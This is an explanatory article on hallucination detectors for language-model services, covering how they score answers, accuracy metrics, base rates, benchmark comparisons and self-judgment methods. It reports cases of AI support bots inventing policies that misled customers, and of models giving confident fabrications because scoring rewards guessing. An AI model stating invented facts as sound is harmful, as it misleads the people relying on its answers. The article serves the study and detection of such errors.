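# Hallucination detectors for language-model services: why one is not enough and how several are combined

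## What a hallucination detector does and how its accuracy is measured

A hallucination detector automatically scores a language model's answers for the risk that they contain a hallucination. A hallucination is a statement presented as sound that is false or lacks support in the source the model should have relied on. Companies that build customer support, search or medical tools on language models use detectors because fabricated answers sound about as confident as correct ones. Detectors differ in the kind of evidence they use, called their signal. Some use a model to judge the answer, some measure how much repeated answers to the same question disagree, some examine the model's internal state, and some compare the answer with documents. Each kind misses some hallucinations, which is the usual argument for combining several.

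A support email from April 2025 shows where a detector could be used. Customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were logged out when they switched devices, and they wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no new policy, and Sam was an AI bot. The news spread quickly among developers, some users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug.

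Nothing stopped that email between the model and the customer, which is where a detector would sit. It would receive the customer's question and the draft reply, perhaps along with Cursor's help pages, and return a score from 0 to 1. The company would choose a threshold beforehand, and the detector would flag any draft that scored at or above it. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags a draft that scores 0.9. It does not correct the draft itself, but the service can then withhold it, rewrite it or hand the case to a person. If the draft scores 0.3, it goes through, and the customer reads about the invented policy as Cursor's customers did.

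### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

An answer can disagree with known facts or lack support in the documents the model was given, and the two failures need different checks. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for hallucination detectors, uses "factuality" for agreement with what is known about the world and "source faithfulness" for support from a supplied or retrieved text.

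In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, which Gizmodo reprinted, a customer who had "already traveled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which, as Business Law Today recounts, excluded requests made after the journey. Given its date, the chatbot may not have run on a language model, but comparing its answer with the page it cited would have caught the error, and services now automate that check. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) notes that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

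When the document is wrong, an answer can have one of the two failures without the other. Suppose a shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week but didn't update its help page. A detector that compares answers with the help page will pass the false answer "30 days" and flag the correct answer "14 days", because only the first matches the page. A detector with access to the shop's current rules will do the reverse. Belikova and Rykov's definition of factuality covers this case because it ties the facts to a point in time.

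### Why models fabricate

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to produce likely text, which may be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. They treat the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus some corrections that are small in the cases that matter here. Classification is easy when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears rarely or never in the training text, the model has no basis for distinguishing it from the 364 wrong dates. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly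 once in the training text, the theory predicts hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Human raters also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and their preferences shape the rewards used in training (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

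The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be of little use. Their argument does explain a result they got from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. They asked it for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

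Newer models still hallucinate, but less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, so the test is useful for comparing the two models but not for estimating how often either one misleads people. The AI company Anthropic likewise found hallucination "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6. However, in July 2026 it found that Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and so gives both more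 correct and more incorrect answers, a trade-off that benchmark scoring encourages.

Tone is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that no one could properly fulfil, because they involved a theoretical impossibility or something that does not exist. Confident fabrications made up 66% of all hallucinations. The models with the lowest hallucination rates included some warning in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Even for the models with the lowest rates, a detector that looked only for hedging would have missed most of the hallucinations.

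### What a detector can read

The information a detector can use depends on how much of the model its operator can see. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under the same conditions, distinguishes three levels of access.

At the lowest level of access, the detector has only the model's text. That is enough to prompt the model to rate its confidence, or to sample several answers and compare them, and both methods work with any model that a company rents over the internet. Checking an answer against documents also requires only text from the model, but the detector needs the documents as well.

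The next level adds token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every candidate token before one is chosen. Only some providers share these probabilities with customers. A detector can use them to measure how unsure the model was while it wrote. For example, a detector that prompts a model with "Is this answer true?" needs only text if it uses the written reply, but it needs token probabilities if it uses the probability of the word "False".

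Full access includes internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether an answer is true. In practice, only people who can run the model themselves can use this method, either because they built the model or because its weights are public.

Li and colleagues found that, across their 17 datasets, richer access to a model raised the best performance that detectors reached but did not bring reliable gains. A service that can read activations therefore still has to test whether doing so helps with its own model and questions.

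### Measuring accuracy on 100 answers

Suppose a detector has scored 100 answers and people have determined which ones are hallucinated. The numbers below are invented, with only four different scores to keep the table small.

| Detector's score | Hallucinated answers | Sound answers | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 24 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 48 | 2% |
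| All answers | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinated, is 20%. With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags every answer in the top two rows, of which 16 are hallucinated and 8 are sound. Four measures describe the result.

- **Recall** is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The four it misses are its residual error.
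- **False-alarm rate** is the share of sound answers that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 16 of 24, or 67%. It falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if recall and false-alarm rate stay put.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

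Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector sorts correctly, is less useful. It is 88% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 80%.

All of these numbers change with the threshold. At 0.9, the detector flags only 12 answers, 10 of which are hallucinations, so precision rises to 83% but recall drops to 50%. At 0.3, it catches 19 of the 20 hallucinations but also flags 32 of the 80 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The best threshold depends on how much missed hallucinations and false alarms each harm the service, which can't be determined from the detector alone.

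To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The 20 hallucinated and 80 sound answers in the table form 1,600 pairs. A detector gets one point for each pair in which the hallucinated answer has the higher score and half a point for each tie. The total here is 1,444 points, so the AUROC is 0.90. AUROC is a fair measure of how well a detector ranks answers, but it is a less direct guide to how well the detector will work for a company that has to run it at one threshold, because two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different recall at the false-alarm rate the company can accept.

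A detector can also rank answers well but give misleading probabilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities of error match the observed frequency of error. If the scores in the table are probabilities, about 30% of the answers in the 0.3 row should be hallucinated, but only 11% are. The scores for all 100 answers add up to 31 expected hallucinations, but there were 20. This detector overstates the risk in every row. Halving all its scores would change its calibration but not its AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

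### Why published scores are hard to compare

The table's figures depend on knowing which answers were hallucinated, which is harder to establish than the arithmetic, and the labels for a large benchmark are usually imperfect in some way. Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, use reference answers to label responses to tasks ranging from trivia questions to programming. They left out answers in which the answering model had abstained. This is a reasonable way to label at that scale, but any mistake by the labelling model can raise or lower the detectors' measured accuracy.

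Benchmarks also differ in what they label. Some give a whole answer one label, which a service can use to decide whether to withhold the answer but not to find the sentence that is wrong. Others label individual claims or mark the exact stretch of text that is wrong. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence.

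Human annotators do little better under the strictest scoring. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English examples that several people had marked for hallucinated passages, and scored each annotator's marks against the majority of the others, as they would a detector's output. The average F1 was 0.29 when only identical boundaries counted and 0.65 when overlapping characters earned partial credit. A detector with an F1 of 0.3 on marked passages may therefore be doing about as well as a person or doing badly, depending on how matches were scored. Benchmarks also differ in the source of their errors, since some collect hallucinations that models produced unprompted and others contain errors that researchers inserted deliberately. An AUROC of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another is therefore no evidence that the first detector is better.

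## Why one detector falls short in a live service

At a threshold of 0.6, the detector in the worked example caught 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound answers. Two-thirds of the answers it flagged were hallucinations, but only because 20% of all answers were, a higher rate than most services could tolerate. Where hallucinations are much rarer, most of the answers the same detector flags are sound.

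Suppose a support service sends 10,000 answers a week, of which 500, or 5%, are hallucinated. The detector catches 400 of them and misses 100. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 sound answers, which adds 950 false alarms. Only 400 of its 1,350 flags are right, so its precision is about 30%. If the company then moves to a model that hallucinates in 1% of its answers, the detector catches 80 hallucinations, misses 20 and raises 990 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 7.5%, so a reviewer would have to read about 13 flagged answers to find one hallucination.

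| Base rate | Hallucinated answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)). For half the flags to be right (50% precision) at 80% recall, the false-alarm rate can be at most 4.2% when 5% of answers are hallucinated, and at most 0.8% when 1% are.

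At a higher threshold of 0.9, the detector had a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. In the service with the 5% base rate, about half its flags would then be correct, but it would miss 250 hallucinations a week instead of 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would cut the misses to 25 but produce 3,800 false alarms.

The flags can be useful even when precision is low. At a 1% base rate, only about 0.2% of the answers the detector passes are hallucinated, so a service that withheld every flagged answer would mislead far fewer customers. But it would also withhold 990 sound answers a week to stop 80 bad ones. The calculation assumes that recall stays at 80% as the model improves. This may be optimistic, since a better model might stop making the obvious errors first and leave those that are harder to detect.

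### What base rate to expect

Laboratories publish hallucination rates for their models, but few of these figures can stand in for a service's base rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 3, 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The earliest copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, a copy from about two hours later gave 2%, and by the next evening the figure was back at 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. A difference of that size nearly halves the precision of the detector above, from 26% at a base rate of 4.2% to 14% at a base rate of 2%.

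The 4.2% may not be a rate of factual errors. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it among the alignment results, and the accompanying text describes a test of whether the model misrepresents its own abilities. Astra did so about a third as often as its predecessor, which fits the listed figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the older model. The system card does little to settle the question. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that it omits even the number of test items.

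According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access grade the responses. About 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The blogger stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, cites a third figure for the same model from OpenAI's documentation, an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell when the model could browse the web. A company's estimate of its detector's precision would depend heavily on which figure it used. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 33% if it judged whole responses at a base rate of 5.8%, but only 6% if it judged single claims at 0.8%.

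Measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*, the model's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contain a factual error only 3% less often. The newer model makes more claims per response, so it has more chances to get one wrong. A service that checks whole answers would see almost no change in its base rate of errors.

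Abstentions also make error rates harder to interpret. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model on questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model answered 12.1% of them wrongly and 55.2% with "unsure". That error rate is low for deliberately hard questions, but if a detector receives only the questions the model answered, about 27% of the answers it checks are wrong. A model that recalls more facts does not necessarily guess less. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the models tested on recall of facts but 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

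A company therefore has to estimate its own base rate by having people check a random sample of its answers. When errors are rare, they have to check many answers. If reviewers find 5 hallucinations in 500 answers, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that range, the detector's precision could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

### Rankings change with the task and the model

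The example's detector is also better than most of the 16 in OpenHalDet, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in June 2026. Its answers came from four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). For detectors that compare repeated answers, the researchers sampled five extra responses to each question and gave every such detector the same five. One detector therefore can't have beaten another because of different prompts or luckier samples.

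The table gives the AUROC of six methods on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The two versions of SelfCheckGPT compare repeated answers in different ways. EigenScore also uses repeated answers, but measures disagreement in the model's internal activations. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes.

| Task | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore | EigenScore | SAPLMA | MIND | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
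| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Science | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tool calls | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
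| Multilingual questions | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Five different detectors each lead on at least one of the eight tasks. SelfCheckGPT-NLI performs well in mathematics (0.81) but barely better than chance in science (0.53). SAPLMA reaches 0.93 on tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, but only 0.67 on summaries. EigenScore has the highest score on code and one of the lowest on summaries. A company that chose its detector by testing it on mathematics questions and then launched a science tutor could end up with one that performs little better than chance.

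Changing the model can also change which detector scores higher. On answers from retrieved documents, PRISM scores 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B and MIND scores 0.65. With Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, PRISM falls to 0.60 and MIND rises to 0.79. Companies replace their models often, and after each replacement the detector they chose could no longer be the best one.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise, since Li and colleagues used a single random seed and tested on only a fifth of each dataset. A fall from 0.81 to 0.53 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the science results come from one dataset, TheoremQA, and may reflect that dataset more than science in general.

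Weaker detectors catch fewer hallucinations in use than their AUROC suggests. AUROC can be roughly converted to recall by assuming that the scores of hallucinated and sound answers both follow bell curves of equal width. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.93 then corresponds to a recall of about 79%, an AUROC of 0.81 to 48%, and an AUROC of 0.67 to 25%. So the detector with 80% recall in the base-rate example is about as good as the best result in the table. On summaries, where no detector exceeded 0.70 with any of the four models, a service would miss roughly three in four hallucinations at that false-alarm rate. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to be right in half its flags at a 1% base rate while keeping 80% recall.

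The main limitation is the size of the models. Li and colleagues ran only selected experiments on a model with 70 billion parameters, while companies now mostly rent far more capable models, whose errors may be harder or easier to detect. GPT-4o-mini's labels are another weakness. They should be dependable for a sum with one right result, but less so for a summary, which can differ from the reference answer and still be accurate. Mislabelled summaries may be part of why every detector did badly on that task. Newer models and better labels could therefore change the absolute scores. These weaknesses do not explain the changes in ranking as easily, and the ranking is what matters to someone choosing one detector for a mixed service.

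### Real conversations

Most of OpenHalDet's questions came from existing test sets, and people using a chatbot ask messier things. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. It contains 400 English conversations of two exchanges each. Annotators labelled all 800 responses by hand and found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%). The rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and numbers and for questions about dates and times.

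The researchers then tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as judge models. Each judge read a question and its response, without a search tool or reference answers, and decided whether the response contained a hallucination. The researchers also took a majority vote within each of three groups of judges. The table below shows the two best single judges and the three votes. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

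| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 64% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 62% | 28% |
| Vote of Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 66% | 63% | 20% |
| Vote of Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 64% | 61% | 20% |
| Vote of five models | 60% | 58% | 59% | 17% |

The best F1 from a single judge was 64%. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 48%, which is higher than the weakest judge, Mistral-7B, at 38%. Gemma-3-27B had the highest recall, at 72%, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the sound responses.

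None of the three votes beat the best single judge on precision, recall or F1. Compared with Qwen-3-32B alone, the best vote caught three more hallucinations and raised 16 more false alarms. A difference that small in 800 responses could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that voting makes detection worse, but it does show that adding detectors doesn't reliably improve it. Ren and colleagues suspect that the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

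Giving the judges the earlier exchange before they assessed the later one made little difference either. Qwen-3-32B's precision rose to 68% and its recall fell to 61%, leaving its F1 almost unchanged. Most of the other judges did slightly worse.

Precision would be lower in a service where hallucinations are rarer than in the benchmark. If Qwen-3-32B kept the same recall and false-alarm rate in a service where 5% of 10,000 answers were hallucinated, it would catch about 323 hallucinations, miss 177 and raise about 1,630 false alarms. Its precision would be about 17%, compared with 63% on the benchmark.

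It is unclear how far this applies today. The judges were open models well behind today's best, and Ren and colleagues gave them no examples to learn from. A stronger judge would probably do better, but the responses came from 2023 models, and errors by current models may be harder to spot. The study is good evidence that an off-the-shelf judge can fail on ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how well a 2026 judge would do on answers from a 2026 model.

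### Why published scores carry over badly

A company that reads that a detector has an F1 of 85% needs to know what the benchmark counted as an error. In one AuthenHallu example, a user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug's effects instead. Ren and colleagues labelled the response a hallucination because it conflicted with the user's input, a category that covers 85 of their 251 hallucinations. A fact-checker might pass such a response, because an answer can miss the question without containing anything false. This would lower the fact-checker's recall on the benchmark, even though a company interested only in false statements might not care about the missed case.

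Other benchmarks define hallucination differently, as Belikova and Rykov describe in *Mycelium*. FaithBench, a benchmark of summaries, has a separate label for "benign" hallucinations, such as additions to the source that a reader might accept. RAGTruth, which covers answers based on retrieved documents, separates conflicts with the document from additions the document doesn't support. Benchmarks with only two labels merge these cases, so a detector that finds contradictions well and unsupported additions badly can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. A company whose main problem is unsupported additions couldn't tell from the score which detector finds them better.

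Benchmarks that check individual claims have a further problem, because the answer must first be split into claims. "The airline refunds bereavement fares within 90 days of the journey" could be one claim or three. The split changes the number of claims to get right, and therefore the score, even if the answer and the detector stay the same. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

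Even a sensible scoring rule can give poor predictions a high score. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure for detectors that mark the false passages in an answer. It gives full credit for marking any part of a passage, which is fair to a detector that marks only a wrong date where the annotator underlined the whole sentence. But in their test, predictions that marked a single character inside each passage also earned a perfect score, though they covered only about 3% of the annotated text. They recommend also reporting a measure of how much the predicted and annotated text overlap.

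The errors may also be artificial. To build HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, researchers told ChatGPT to write plausible but factually incorrect answers. Another benchmark, PsiloQA, withholds the context that a model needs to answer. These methods produce thousands of hallucinations with little effort, whereas collecting natural ones requires checking many correct answers too. But a detector may learn the patterns of deliberate errors, which may differ from those of unintended ones. Ren and colleagues warn about this, as do Belikova and Rykov. It is a reason to distrust a high score on induced errors, though how much worse a detector does on natural ones has to be measured in each case.

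### When people disagree about the label

A drawback of natural errors is that somebody has to decide which answers contain them. In AuthenHallu, three trained annotators independently labelled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.59, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each annotator marked about 31% of responses as hallucinated, a kappa of 0.59 means that any two of them disagreed on roughly one response in six.

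The lead annotator settled the disagreements, and a single annotator labelled the other 200 conversations, so the benchmark's labels in many of the difficult cases are one careful person's judgement. Ren and colleagues also scored the annotators against one another, as they would a detector, and the average F1 was 74%. The best judge's 64% looks less bad by comparison, because much of its shortfall from a perfect score is in cases where trained people also disagree.

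Label errors distort a detector's measured recall more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector is perfect, and the annotators find every real hallucination but also mislabel 2% of the sound answers as hallucinated. At a base rate of 31%, the detector's measured recall would be about 96%. At a base rate of 5%, 10,000 answers would include 500 real hallucinations and 190 mislabelled sound answers. The detector would flag only the 500, so its measured recall would be 72%. A company testing a detector on its own traffic can therefore badly underestimate it, and should have a second person check the answers on which the detector and the label disagree.

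### What accurate enough depends on

The AUROC a detector needs depends on the service. Services differ most in the harm a missed hallucination can do. Recommending a film that doesn't exist wastes a few minutes, while an invented drug dose could injure someone. A detector that misses one hallucination in five may improve a film recommendation service but be unacceptable as the only safeguard in a medical one.

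The burden of false alarms also depends on what a flag triggers. If the model just tries again, the service uses a little more time and computing power. If a person has to review the answer, the volume of traffic matters. In the example with a 1% base rate, the detector flags 1,070 of 10,000 answers, which take about 53 hours to review at three minutes each. A team of two could do that in a week, but not if 10,000 answers arrived every day. A service with 200 answers a day would have about 21 flags, or an hour of work, and its operators might be happy with a precision of 7.5%.

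Most general-purpose services handle many kinds of task, have base rates of hallucination low enough for false alarms to accumulate, and make some serious errors. For these services, the results in OpenHalDet and AuthenHallu are strong evidence against relying on any one of the detectors tested. They are weaker evidence for combining detectors, because voting did not help in AuthenHallu.

One detector may be enough when the job is narrow, such as when a company runs its own open model to turn customers' requests into calls to a booking system. SAPLMA, the classifier that did best on tool calls with Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 on that task across the four main models. If the service regenerates each flagged call, a false-alarm rate of 10% means generating about 10% more calls, which takes little compute. A missed error might put a customer on the wrong train, but the customer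 can catch it if the system shows the booking before charging for it. Adding a second detector might cost the company more than the errors it prevented would have.

The company would need labelled calls to train the classifier, because SAPLMA was trained on examples from the same dataset that Li and colleagues tested it on. The company would also have to retrain and retest the classifier after changing the model. If it later used the model to summarise customers' complaints, it couldn't assume that the classifier would work there, even after retraining, because SAPLMA's AUROC on summaries was between 0.57 and 0.67.

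## Asking a language model whether the answer is correct

The judges in AuthenHallu relied on the simplest signal, a language model's assessment of the answer. This kind of detector needs no documents or training examples, but the judging model can use only the question, the answer and what it learned in training.

An invented citation makes a good test case. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a study on napping and memory in older adults, and it cites a nonexistent article in a real journal: "Hartmann and Liu (2014), 'Daytime napping and memory in older adults', *Journal of Sleep Research* 23(4)."

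### Three ways to ask

The service can have the model put a number on its own answer, which is called stated or verbalised confidence. After the citation, it sends a follow-up request:

> On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you that the answer you just gave is correct?

If the model replies "85", the detector gives the answer a risk score of 0.15. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) uses a similar prompt. The scale varies between studies. The prompts in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ask for a decimal, a single digit, or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high". A service can also ask for the confidence rating in its original prompt, so that the model returns it with the answer.

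A true-or-false check instead starts a new prompt and presents the model's answer as a proposal:

> Question: Which study looks at napping and memory in older adults? Proposed answer: Hartmann and Liu (2014), "Daytime napping and memory in older adults". Is this answer (A) true or (B) false?

Here the detector uses the probability that the model gives to "(A)", the option for "true", rather than the written reply. If that probability is 0.7, the risk score is 0.3. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. If the provider doesn't share token probabilities, the service gets only "true" or "false". There is then no threshold to adjust, so the detector has a single recall and false-alarm rate.

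Or the service can send the question and the answer to a different model:

> Another system wrote the answer below. Check each statement in it, explain any error you find, and end with CORRECT or INCORRECT.

The separate judge can give a verdict, a number or a probability, as the author model can.

### Why a model can catch its own errors

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Solving a sudoku takes a search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. A model that has written 17 × 24 = 418 can redo the multiplication and get 408.

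A new prompt also changes the task. While a model is writing, it has to continue the text it has begun. After "Hartmann and Liu (2014)", the likely continuation is a title, and the model has no natural point at which to withdraw the citation. When it answers a true-or-false prompt, it only has to produce one token and can still choose either option.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested the check on models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and passage completion. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The difference grew with model size, which suggests that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking than at answering. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them further improved its judgment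 of short answers, but helped less with long ones.

The evidence that the fresh prompt itself matters is weaker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had models look for them. Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new session also left out the original request, so even this small difference may have another cause.

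### How well the model's opinion tracks its errors

Models are usually overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The company could correct for a constant nine-point excess by moving the detector's threshold, but confidence also changes too little with difficulty, which is a larger problem. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. On the hardest version, the probability they gave averaged 34% when the true figure was about 10%, while on easier versions they tended to be underconfident. Models were also overconfident when judging supplied answers from HaluEval, about half of which were deliberate fabrications.

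A detector that relies on a model's stated confidence needs that confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference can be small. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model's stated confidence averaged about 0.93 when it was right and 0.84 when it was wrong, before any training to improve these estimates.

Frontier models vary widely in how well they estimate the chance that their answers are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded the models by Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the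 outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

These scores depend both on how often a model is right and on how well its confidence tracks whether it is right, but comparing them with the score for constant confidence partly separates the two. A model that is right in a share *a* of cases and states *a* every time scores *a*(1 − *a*), which cannot exceed 0.25. Flash-Lite's score therefore shows overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% throughout would have scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 means that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.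 A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, against 0.208 for a constant 70.5%. The volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini's, though one person with a search engine is hardly a fair comparison.

The probability a model assigns to "true" usually distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones better than the confidence number it states. On question answering in OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.77 for the true-or-false check, depending on the model.

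*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain yes-or-no self-judgment with two other detectors on four datasets of factual questions: SelfCheckGPT, using 15 further samples per answer, and SAPLMA, a trained probe. The table gives the average macro F1, the mean of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones.

| Model | Self-judgment | SelfCheckGPT | SAPLMA |
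|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.3% | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.4% | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% |

Self-judgment worked poorly with the two small models. With the two larger ones, it did about as well as SelfCheckGPT and needed one extra call instead of 15. All four models are old, and the table doesn't show whether the trend continues in current ones.

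### Whether reasoning first helps

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and in most experiments this makes their stated confidence more useful. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) varied how much reasoning a DeepSeek model could write before answering. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On questions that only required retrieving a fact, longer reasoning did not improve accuracy but continued to improve calibration. A second model that read only the reasoning could recover nearly the same signal, which implies that much of the uncertainty is visible in the text.

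*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) says the models improved because they explore alternative answers. If a model's reasoning switches between "Hartmann and Liu" and "Hartmann and Lin", or between 2012 and 2014, the switching is evidence of uncertainty, and the model can lower its stated confidence. Models without reasoning training also improved when given examples of this behaviour.

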